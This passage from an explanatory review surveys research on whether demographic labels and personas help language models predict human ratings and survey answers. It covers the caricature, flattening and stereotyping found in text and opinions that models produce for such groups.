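*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used 23 open models and compared whole distributions of intimacy, politeness and offensiveness ratings instead of averages. Averages can hide disagreement. Four men and four women gave one Reddit comment the same average offensiveness rating, but the women disagreed far more. The men all rated it "barely" or "somewhat" offensive, while two women found it not offensive at all, one somewhat offensive and one very offensive. Told to answer as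 a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all".

The researchers scored each prediction with the measure that Santurkar and colleagues used for polls, where 1 is a perfect match. They then subtracted the score the model got without a profile, so a negative result means naming a group made the model's predictions match that group's responses less closely.

Profiles had almost no effect on average for models trained to follow instructions, such as chatbots, but they helped with some groups and hurt with others. On offensiveness, the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.035 for women and for Asian raters. Larger models matched human ratings better overall but did not benefit more from profiles.

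The next table shows how far each group's offensiveness ratings differed from the average for all raters, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much the profile changed the instruction-trained models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
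| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The profile exaggerated the difference for Black raters and created a false one for women. Exaggeration alone wouldn't explain why the match with Black raters got worse, since a change of 0.080 is closer to the true 0.052 than no change. The match got worse mainly because these models already tended to rate comments as too offensive, so raising their ratings increased the error.

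Politeness ratings show the same pattern in reverse. The models initially underrated politeness, and most profiles raised their ratings, which improved the match. But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. So a better score after adding a label is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the group.

Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, improved for every group when given profiles. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that instruction training may be a source of the uneven effects. But the base models also overrated offensiveness without profiles, and profiles mostly lowered their ratings, so part of their gain probably came from correcting a general error too.

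In these comparisons, each text has only about six ratings, so a group's "distribution" for one text may come from one or two raters. The researchers checked their main comparisons with methods less sensitive to small numbers of raters, and the overall pattern held.

### Training on individual raters

Prompting, then, wastes or distorts some of the information that labels could give a model. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, would fix this. They combined five datasets into about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people, each rating labeled with the rater's race, age, gender and education. The data don't include political identity, so the study tests demographic labels in the narrow sense.

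The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to predict the rating that a particular person gave a particular text. They trained separate versions on four kinds of input:

- the text alone
- the text and the rater's four demographic labels
- the text and an ID number for the rater
- the text, the labels and the ID number

If a model trains on many ratings marked with an ID number such as 72, it can learn that the rater is, for instance, hard to offend. It can do this even though the number contains no information about the rater's background.

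The first test used new texts, rated by people whose ratings of other texts the model had trained on. Adding demographic labels improved predictions on all five tasks, which prompting had not done. Adding ID numbers improved predictions much more, and using both was not substantially different from using ID numbers alone.

The second test used new raters.

| Task | What people rated | Raters in training | New raters in the test |
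|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | Tweets | 182 | 53 |
| Offensiveness | Reddit comments | 183 | 53 |
| Politeness | Emails | 354 | 102 |
| Safety | Chatbot conversations | 86 | 25 |
| Sentiment | Tweets | 1,036 | 297 |

ID numbers could not help here because the model had never trained on these people's ratings. Demographic labels should still have helped if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to rate emails, but they gave a negligible gain over the text alone.

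Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the labels in the first test had in effect served as ID numbers for individual raters. For example, only one of the intimacy raters was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education or less, so his four labels identified him uniquely. But 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, and the model could not determine from their labels which of them had rated a tweet.

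The researchers therefore went back to the first test and scored raters with unique profiles separately from raters with the most common ones. Labels helped most for raters with unique profiles and gave no consistent or substantial gain for those with common profiles, so the model had mostly learned to recognize individuals.

The researchers also mention that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that shape their ratings more strongly. Recognition is the simpler explanation, since meaningless ID numbers produced a larger gain of the same kind.

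A stronger objection is that 183 people may be too few to learn from when demographics explain only 3% of the variance in their ratings. The sentiment task had over a thousand raters in training and showed no real gain either, but Occhipinti and colleagues point out that its raters were all over 50, which limits what a model could learn about age. A much larger dataset might teach a model some small demographic effects, but Hu and Collier's regressions suggest that these would still add little to predictions about individuals.

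However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study by Fleisig and colleagues (2023) in which demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, while raters' ID numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues do not know why the results differ, but suggest that the datasets or model designs may be responsible.

Hwang and colleagues found that people's past answers predict their opinions better than demographic labels do. The success of ID numbers fits this finding, since an ID number helps only because the model has trained on that person's past ratings. It doesn't help with people who weren't in the training data, which is one reason to train models to use written value profiles instead.

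### Why labels help more with groups

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer a statistical explanation for why labels can fail with individuals and still be useful for groups. They divide a person's rating into three parts:

rating = baseline for the text + typical deviation for people with that profile + personal remainder.

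Labels can help a model estimate the deviation but not the personal remainder. When researchers average the ratings of n people, the remainders partly cancel, and the expected squared error becomes

error in the model's estimate + σ²/n,

where σ² is the variance of the personal remainders.

Suppose that labels would correct an error of 0.05 in the model's estimate for a group, and that σ² is 0.2. For one person, the correction reduces the expected squared error from 0.2025 to 0.2, or by about 1%. For the average of 50 people, it reduces the expected squared error from 0.0065 to 0.004, or by 38%. The labels remove 0.0025 in both cases, but the error that remains is 50 times larger for one person.

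Wang and colleagues' data fit this account. In three datasets of offensiveness ratings, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about the same text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

They then trained three versions of each of four small models. The first version received only the text, the second also received the rater's demographic labels, and the third also had to reason about how someone with those labels might react.

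| What the researchers scored | Text only | With labels | With labels and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings: accuracy (higher is better) | 58.3% | 58.0% | 56.5% |
| Group averages: squared error (lower is better) | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Average of all raters: squared error (lower is better) | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Training with labels did not improve predictions for individuals, as Orlikowski and colleagues had found, but it did improve predictions of averages.

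The largest improvement was for the average of all raters, which is odd because differences between groups should mostly cancel out there. Part of the reason is probably that a model with only the text receives the same input for every rater and tends to give the same answer. Varying the profile varies the answers, which makes the average less extreme whether or not the model is right about any group. When Wang and colleagues had models estimate directly what share of people would find a text offensive, the text-only versions put it below 10% for 37% of texts. With labels, they did so for about 26% of texts, while the share was actually below 10% for 17%. Labels therefore help partly by leading models to predict more disagreement among people.

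With reasoning, the models' adjustments also tracked which groups tended to give higher or lower ratings overall. But the models were barely better than chance at identifying which texts a group would react to unusually.

### Training on a group's distribution of answers

If labels are mainly informative about groups, it makes sense to train the model to predict the distribution of a group's answers. In Dolores's town, 180 of the 300 residents over 50 support the hospital bus. A model trained on their individual answers, with only "over 50" as a description, gets the same input 300 times, followed by "support" 180 times and "oppose" 120 times. It fits these examples best by giving "support" a probability of 60% and "oppose" 40%. Researchers can also skip the individual answers and train the model directly on the 60/40 split.

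Either way, the model has learned all it can from the label. Its probabilities match the group's actual split exactly, but its predictions about individual residents are no better than before.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) describes this kind of training on a large scale. The researchers built SubPOP, a collection of poll results that pairs groups with their answers and is 6.5 times larger than earlier collections. They argue that such explicit pairs are rare in ordinary training text. Fine-tuning on SubPOP reduced the distance between predicted and real answer distributions by 32 to 46% compared with the best alternatives.

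This improvement is far larger than any that labels have produced for individuals, but some of it could come from learning how people answer polls in general rather than learning about particular groups. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' model improved when the prompt said only that the respondent was American.

Researchers can also train on what members of a group write. OpinionGPT is a version of the small model Phi-3 with a separate add-on for each of several groups. Its developers trained each one on posts from a Reddit forum where members of that group answer questions, such as r/AskAGerman. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared OpinionGPT with ordinary Phi-3 given persona prompts, using 193 World Values Survey questions and covering ten groups, including Germans, women, older people and conservatives.

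For all ten groups, OpinionGPT's answers to individual questions were closer to the real distribution than unmodified Phi-3's, and for eight they were also closer than those from persona prompts. Persona prompts made a group's answers too uniform, often reducing them to a single response, while OpinionGPT often produced more disagreement than the group really had.

Williams and colleagues then tested whether the models reproduced the correlations between people's answers to different questions. In real data, groups that give a high answer to one question tend to give high or low answers to certain others. The researchers calculated these correlations for every pair of questions and for pairs of broad topics, then measured how closely each model's pattern resembled the human one. A score of 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no resemblance.

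| Source of answers | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers, shuffled to remove the pattern | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| One half of the human data compared with the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods did badly at reproducing which opinions go together, and OpinionGPT did worse, although it was better on single questions. Williams and colleagues suggest that training a separate add-on for each group may let the groups diverge, whereas persona prompts all use the same model. A researcher could therefore use OpinionGPT to estimate how Germans answer one question and still be badly wrong about how their answers to different questions are related.

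These correlations are between the average answers of ten groups, and Robinson warned against treating such correlations as correlations between individuals. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can predict which opinions an individual German is likely to hold together. Phi-3 is also a small model, and Reddit users are younger than the general population, which may be why OpinionGPT was less accurate for older people.

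Training on demographic labels can teach a model roughly how a group's answers to a given question are distributed. Researchers have not shown that it teaches a model what a particular member of the group thinks, and Orlikowski and colleagues' results for new raters are good evidence that it usually doesn't.

### Labels and reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores replies so that training can make high-scoring ones more likely. If these scores depended on demographic labels, this training could teach a chatbot to adapt its replies to a user's group.

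Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models change their scores very little when the prompt mentions a demographic group. Elle had seven open reward models score the possible answers to OpinionQA questions. The prompt stated the group as a short self-description, as an instruction to answer like a member, or as the answer to an earlier question. The effects were statistically detectable but tiny (0.064 to 0.148 on a scale where 1 is the maximum). In most cases, the scores matched a group's opinions better when the prompt did not mention that group.

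A chatbot trained with such a reward model would probably learn little about adapting to labels. But Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models may respond more to labels.

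## Caricature in text written for demographic personas

In a poll, a demographic label can only change which listed answer a model picks. In free text, it can affect much more of the response. When a prompt asks for a comment by an 80-year-old about gardening, the model can write about gardening or about being 80. The text is a caricature if it exaggerates the traits associated with the group and leaves out what varies among its members. Researchers rarely have a real person's comment for comparison, so they often use other text from the same model.

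### Marked words

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 self-descriptions covering 15 combinations of race and gender. They then looked for marked words, which a model uses significantly more often for one group than for a default group. The defaults were white people and men, because American texts tend not to mention their race or gender.

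GPT-4 gave its Asian woman persona almond-shaped eyes, a petite frame and irises that held "the stories and secrets of my ancestry", while it gave its white man persona pale skin that sometimes reddened in the sun.

For Black and white personas, the researchers also compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same prompt. The models used more words from published lists of stereotypes than people did, but only words that seem positive or neutral, such as "tall" and "athletic". A filter for insults would miss this kind of stereotyping.

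### How CoMPosT measures caricature

Marked words show that a model portrays two groups differently, but real members of the groups may differ too. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) therefore proposed a stricter, two-part test for caricature in *CoMPosT*. The first part, individuation, is met if a classifier can distinguish text written for the persona from text written for nobody in particular. The second, exaggeration, is met if the text resembles the model's stock portrayal of the group more than an ordinary comment on the topic.

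The name stands for context, model, persona and topic. In the main experiment, the context was an online forum and the model was GPT-4, which wrote 100 comments for each of three kinds of prompt:

- **Persona and topic:** a nonbinary person comments on cars.
- **Topic only:** "a person" comments on cars. This is the default-persona comparison.
- **Persona only:** a nonbinary person posts a comment, on no stated topic. This is the default-topic comparison.

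To test individuation, the researchers converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a classifier on 80% of the comments to distinguish "persona and topic" comments from "topic only" comments, and tested it on the rest. An accuracy of 50%, the level expected from guessing, would rule out caricature.

To measure exaggeration, they found the words that distinguish persona-only comments from topic-only comments, using the same statistics as for marked words. For a nonbinary person and the topic of dressing for a funeral, the persona words included "gender" and "identity", and the topic words included "family" and "dress". The researchers averaged the embeddings of each set of words and drew an axis from the topic average to the persona average. They then calculated how closely a comment aligns with that axis (its cosine similarity) and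 rescaled the result:

exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s is the average similarity of the comments under test, s_topic is that of the topic-only comments, and s_persona is that of the persona-only comments. A score of 0 means that the comments read like comments on the topic from no particular persona, and a score of 1 means that they read like the persona's comments on no particular topic.

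Suppose a model writes comments about a leaking tap for a 67-year-old woman like Dolores. The comments and numbers below are invented.

| Prompt | Typical comment | Similarity to axis | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | "Shut the water off first. It's nearly always the washer." | −0.30 | 0 |
| Persona only | "At 67 I'm still learning, and so grateful for this community!" | 0.50 | 1 |
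| Both, model A | "I'm 67 with bad wrists, so I use a longer wrench on the nut." | −0.22 | 0.10 |
| Both, model B | "You're never too old to learn! Fixing a tap at 67 taught me patience." | 0.30 | 0.75 |

For model A, s is −0.22, so the score is 0.08/0.80, or 0.10. A classifier could recognize both models' comments as an older woman's, perhaps getting 36 of 40 test comments right. But only model B's comments are caricature, because they use the tap as an excuse to talk about age. Model A's comments draw on her age to make a point about taps.

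### Which groups and topics scored worst

Cheng and colleagues tested 14 personas defined by race, gender, age or politics. The classifier could distinguish text written for each persona from text written for "a person" at better than chance. On the forum, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. When GPT-4 answered poll questions in an interview format instead, 80-year-olds replaced Black personas among the five most exaggerated. Men and women had the lowest scores.

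GPT-4's comments about learning to read music illustrate a high score. Writing as a nonbinary guitarist, it called the process "a really empowering journey" that "transcends the limits of gender". Its male persona recommended a guide with clear step-by-step explanations.

Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships and finance produced the most caricature. Exaggeration fell as topics became more specific, in a series that ran from "health" to a detailed question about coping with a dark period. A detailed question probably gives the model more to write about besides the persona. Prompt writers can therefore try to reduce caricature by making the topic more specific, without changing the description of the person.

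Text can contain stereotypes and still score low. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no stated topic, it praised a new vacuum cleaner. The comments it wrote as a woman on specific topics scored low because they didn't mention cleaning much. The measure also uses no human text, so it can't show whether real nonbinary people would mention gender when discussing cars.

### Groups as outsiders describe them

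*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared models with 3,200 participants in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability and combinations of race and gender. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B) answered in the role of each identity.

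The researchers then tested whether the models' answers were closer to real members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures of similarity for each model and question. The table lists the identities for which the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in more than half of these comparisons.

| Persona | What is life like for you in America? | Political opinions |
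|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Generation Z | half or fewer | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | half or fewer | 26 of 48 |

When prompted to respond to a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person might imagine that a blind person thinks about this.

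Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to training text, which seldom records who wrote it. Text that mentions a group may well be written by outsiders. White people, for example, rarely remark on their own race, so much of the text about being white may come from others. This explanation is plausible. However, most of the 16 identities did not show the effect in a majority of comparisons, and it disappeared when the task was to rate a comment's toxicity or rewrite a text more positively.

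Flattening was much more consistent, with the models' answers varying less than people's for nearly every model, identity and measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of five answer categories across 100 responses. Their nonbinary personas kept describing people who ignored their pronouns, while a real participant explained using both "he/him" and "they/them".

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, did not solve this. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's text was partly nonsensical, and its answers still varied less than people's on three of the four measures.

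### When a label conflicts with a stated view

Suppose Dolores's profile says that she is a conservative who wants higher taxes to pay for the hospital bus. A model writing in her voice should keep her stated opinion on taxes. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested whether models do this.

The study used 60 views from OpinionQA on politics, race and gender, chosen because liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, or men and women differ most on them. Seven models wrote statements for a persona who held each view. Some prompts gave only the view, while others added a label for the group in which the view is more common (a congruous persona) or less common (an incongruous persona). GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned view or its opposite, and its judgements closely matched those of human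 raters.

| Subject of the view | View alone | With a congruous label | With an incongruous label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The percentages are the share of statements that supported the assigned view. On average, this share was 9.7 percentage points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. Compared with giving the model the view alone, adding a label that fitted the view barely raised the share, while adding a political label that didn't fit lowered it by about 16 points. For someone who has already stated a view, adding a label therefore had almost no benefit and risked making the model write the opposite.

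Labels interfered with stated views, but the models still followed those views in most cases. Many people are still at risk of being misrepresented. In Pew data, Liu and colleagues found that 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

Text written for incongruous personas also exaggerated the group less (0.114 against 0.146 on a measure adapted from CoMPosT). Adding an unexpected view to a persona can therefore make the text less of a caricature, if the model keeps to that view.

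Of the seven models, GPT-3.5-Turbo followed its profiles most closely. It kept at least 98% of the incongruous views on race and gender, but only 83.5% of those on politics. Its output was also the least varied, with many statements making similar points, so following the profiles more closely did not make the personas more lifelike.

These models are old, but small models still struggle with unusual views. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 7 to 8 billion parameters drifting towards the expected answer when a person's view is atypical. Chu and colleagues trained add-ons that pull the model back towards the person's actual answers, which raised accuracy on Pew questions from about 28% to between 38% and 41%. However, the trained versions also had more context from earlier turns, and the scores combine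 typical and unusual views, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from handling unusual views better.

### What changes with the wording of the prompt

How a prompt conveys a demographic label affects how often stereotyped phrases appear. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared nine kinds of prompt on five open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. A prompt could tell the model "You are a Hispanic woman", ask it to think of a Hispanic woman, or present such a woman's answers to an interviewer's questions about race and gender. It could also replace the explicit label with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", or with a form-like entry.

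Interview formats and names produced the fewest marked words in all five models. They also reduced how often models answered English prompts in another language. When the prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to think of an explicitly Hispanic person, 69.5% of its self-descriptions were not in English, compared with none in the interview format. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, switching languages slightly more often in interviews than when the prompt stated its persona directly.

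The same study also tested whether these prompts brought survey answers closer to those of real groups. For OLMo-2-7B, the best of the five models, the interview format reduced the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the label was explicit. When a name signaled the group instead, the distance stayed at 0.14 in every format. Names may reduce stereotyping partly because they convey the group less clearly. For example, given the surname Jeanbaptiste, which is common among Black Americans, one model described a history enthusiast from Paris.

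Wang and colleagues also tried replacing labels with names, such as "Darnell Pierre" for "Black man". This often moved the answers of Black personas closer to those of real Black participants, though not for Black men in Llama-2, and it helped white personas less. To reduce the chance that a name suggests the wrong group, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) uses a name only if at least 90% of the people with it in North Carolina's voter records belong to the intended group.

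A researcher who only wants varied responses, for instance to find problems with a new product, may not need demographic labels. Wang and colleagues compared these labels with political leanings, personality types, star signs and short invented biographies ("i have a cat named george"). In every model, at least one alternative produced at least as wide a range of responses as race, gender, age or disability did. The biographies usually did best. Star signs did well in one model, so variety is not evidence of accuracy. Demographic labels also produced clichés. GPT-4 opened replies with "Hey sis" when assigned the persona of a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when assigned that of a white man.

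Asking a model to speak as a group member can also give very different results from asking it what members would say. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people and two models inkblots and abstract art and collected their word associations. A classifier then predicted from the words alone whether they came from a Republican or a Democrat.

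| Source of the words | Speaking for oneself or as a persona | Predicting what a group would say |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 90.4% |

Real Republicans and Democrats used indistinguishable words, and so did GPT-4o mini when it played a member of each party. But when it predicted what members of each party would see, its words for the two parties differed sharply. People also exaggerated the difference in their predictions, though much less. The prediction prompt for both people and models included a false claim that research had found group differences, so the figures may overstate how much a model stereotypes without that claim. Personality was an exception, as the models' words were already easy to tell apart when they played introverts and extroverts.

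### What persists in recent models

Larger models have not reliably reduced caricature. In experiments by Lutz and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B produced the most marked words and the least varied self-descriptions, while the much smaller OLMo-2-7B did best. On survey questions, Llama-3.3-70B assigned more than 99.9% of its probability to a single answer in 88% of cases. It was good at identifying a group's majority opinion but represented almost no disagreement within the group. Stock words reported in *Marked Personas* also reappeared, with "resilience" used for Black personas, "faith" for Middle-Eastern personas, and "heritage" for non-white personas in general.

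Lack of variety has proved harder to fix than stereotyped phrases. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a person's own associations with three images and had it predict that person's associations with a fourth. Its answers varied more than when it had only a label, but still less than real people's answers.

A much more detailed profile doesn't solve the problem either. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 invented personas with 26 attributes each, including age, class, politics, hobbies and appearance. The models then answered a 44-item personality questionnaire. The researchers compared the results with the answers of 2,058 Americans on three measures:

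- **Coverage** is the share of human respondents who have at least one simulated persona close to them.
- **Clustering** is about 0.5 for a natural scatter and approaches 1 when personas form tight clumps.
- **Complexity** estimates in how many independent ways the respondents differ from those most similar to them.

| Source of answers | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
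| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Xiao and colleagues use the term persona collapse for the general pattern in which simulated people with different profiles give similar answers. Adding more personas barely reduced it. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers were varied and didn't cluster together, but they were mostly unlike any human's. The invented personas came from many countries, while the human respondents were all from the United States, which could explain some of the mismatch. But Qwen3-32B also produced separate clusters when it was given the American respondents' own profiles.

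The models that followed their profiles most closely also exaggerated most. In Qwen3-32B, personas assigned a high level of a trait scored on average 13.7 standard deviations above those assigned a low level. The researchers contrast this with differences between human groups, where 2 would be huge. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since people chosen for being very high or very low on a trait would also differ a lot, but 13.7 is still extreme.

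When the same personas introduced themselves in free text, 89% of introductions mentioned gender and 86% mentioned country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. Real people may not mention their class either, and the study had no human introductions for comparison.

Models can also make groups too similar. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in the personas' moral judgements, although *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that politics explains far too much of models' answers to multiple-choice surveys. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that models often produce nearly the same output for groups whose members respond very differently. Whether a label exaggerates or erases differences therefore depends on both the task and the model.

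Further training for role-play made the collapse worse in both cases that Xiao and colleagues examined. Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version further trained on literary characters. On the personality questionnaire, 83.7% of CoSER-Llama-8B's answers were the neutral midpoint. The study did not include GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so it does not show whether the strongest current systems collapse in the same way. Within the Qwen3 family, however, the 32-billion-parameter model exaggerated personality differences about three times as much as the 4-billion-parameter one.

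## Stereotyping measured in survey answers

Stereotyping is easier to measure in surveys than in free text, because thousands of people have already answered the same questions. Researchers can calculate how well a label predicts real people's answers, then check whether it predicts a model's answers equally well.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The models answered ten questions from the American General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they answered in the role of about 100 real respondents. The General Social Survey profiles gave age, sex, race, education, region, party and political views. The World Values Survey profiles, from 63 countries, gave age, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in an urban or rural area.

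### A lookup table for comparison

Whether matching 59% of people's answers is a good result depends on how predictable the answers are, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng built a simple baseline that uses no language model. They split the respondents in half and used the first half to find the most common answer among people with the same education, race, sex and political views. They then predicted that answer for everyone in the second half with those labels. If fewer than 20 people in the first half shared all four labels, they used education and race alone, and failing that the most common answer overall. For the World Values Survey, they used country, education and age group, then country alone.

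| Predictor, giving one answer per person | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

The researchers also asked the models for a probability for each option and counted the most likely one as the prediction. Sonnet then tied with the lookup table on the American questions. On the World Values Survey, it reached 27.7%, the best result of any model, but across both formats the models were 11 to 22 points behind the table. On the American questions, an ordinary statistical model using the full profile beat them all, with 62.2%.

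The World Values Survey result understates how close the predictions were, because many of the survey's questions have ten-point scales and an answer that is only one point off counts as wrong. On average, the best model was off by 1.83 points and the lookup table by 1.74.

The table also has the advantage of using real people's answers to the question it predicts. A company with a new question has no such answers and could not use the table. The comparison still shows how well answers can be predicted from a few labels, and none of the models did this better than a table of common answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* mentions a similar result in its review of earlier work, where a purely statistical method matched the best simulated respondents.

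### The stereotyping index

To measure stereotyping, Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the share of variance explained, which statisticians write as η² (eta squared). They calculated it once for people and once for the model, and subtracted:

stereotyping index = η² in the model's answers − η² in people's answers

In Dolores's town, age explained 4% of the variance in support for the hospital bus. If a model answered "support" for everyone over 50 and "oppose" for everyone under 50, age would explain all the variance in its answers, and the index would be 0.96. An index of 0 means that the label predicts the model's answers as well as it predicts people's. A positive index indicates over-determination, meaning that the label predicts the model's answers better than it predicts people's.

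In the most extreme example, political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in a model's answers. Among real people, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. On whether women should look after the home while men earn the money, political views explained about 10% of the variance among people and 60 to 69% in the models.

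Most results were much lower. Apart from one set of answers that was mostly unusable, the median index for each model, survey and format was between 0.03 and 0.14. Chance could explain a good part of a typical index, though not the 67%, because of the sample size. If we sort 100 people into seven categories at random, the categories will explain about 6% of the variance on average. The human figures have almost no such error because they came from thousands of respondents.

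It is also unlikely to explain why larger models did worse, since it should affect models of all sizes about equally. Sonnet had a higher median index than the smaller Haiku in both surveys and both formats, and Llama-3.3-70B had a higher median index than Llama-3.1-8B wherever the smaller model's answers were usable.

### Choosing the wrong group to target

Companies often use simulated customers to find out which customer segment feels most strongly about something. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculated what would happen if a company relied on the models for this.

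When Sonnet gave single answers, the gap between the highest and lowest segments was typically 2.3 times the real gap on the General Social Survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. It ranked the wrong segment highest in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Depending on the model, up to 41% of the international comparisons showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 points or less. Small samples probably contributed to these errors, but some were far too large for sample size to explain. For example, the model's answers about whether the government should provide for everyone differed by 74 points between education levels, compared with less than 5 points among real people.

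A company that checked only the totals might not notice the stereotyping, because the models reproduced the overall spread of answers fairly well when they gave probabilities.

### Answers pulled towards the group's centre

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with and without a demographic profile. Seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, answered 55 World Values Survey questions for each of 1,000 respondents to the survey. The profiles covered age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status.

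The first measure, value alignment accuracy, is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's, averaged over all 1,000 people. A score of 1 means the model's answers rise and fall from question to question exactly as the person's do.

The second measure, the homogenisation rate, is the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer than their own real answers to the centre of their demographic group. The centre is the median answer the group's members gave to each question. If the answers came from another group member picked at random instead of the model, they would be closer to the centre about half the time, so the human baseline is 50%.

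The ideal rate is 0%, not 50%, because a model that reproduced everyone's answers perfectly would never be closer to the group's centre than the person's own answer. A model that always gave the group's centre would have a rate close to 100%. Erratic answers also produce a low rate, so a low rate is a good sign only if accuracy is high.

| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, dialogue |
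|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven models, and the two that did worst without a profile gained the most. The best score with a profile was 0.617, barely above the 0.599 that Qwen2.5-7B reached without one. So the large gains probably come mostly from correcting a poor default, and only a little from information about the individual.

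A model could have a high homogenisation rate just because it gives moderate answers, which are near the centre of almost any group. Zhong and colleagues checked for this with a permutation test, shuffling the group labels among the 1,000 people 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. If the rate for the real groups is higher than for 95% of the shuffled ones, the model's answers are close to the centre of the person's own group in particular.

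Five models passed this test for all six attributes. Qwen2.5-7B passed for only three and Llama-3.1-8B for one, so blandness may explain much of Qwen2.5-7B's 69.4%. The test shows that the labels affected the answers, but not by how much. With 1,000 people, a difference of a few points between real and shuffled groups could be enough to pass.

### The same facts in a conversation

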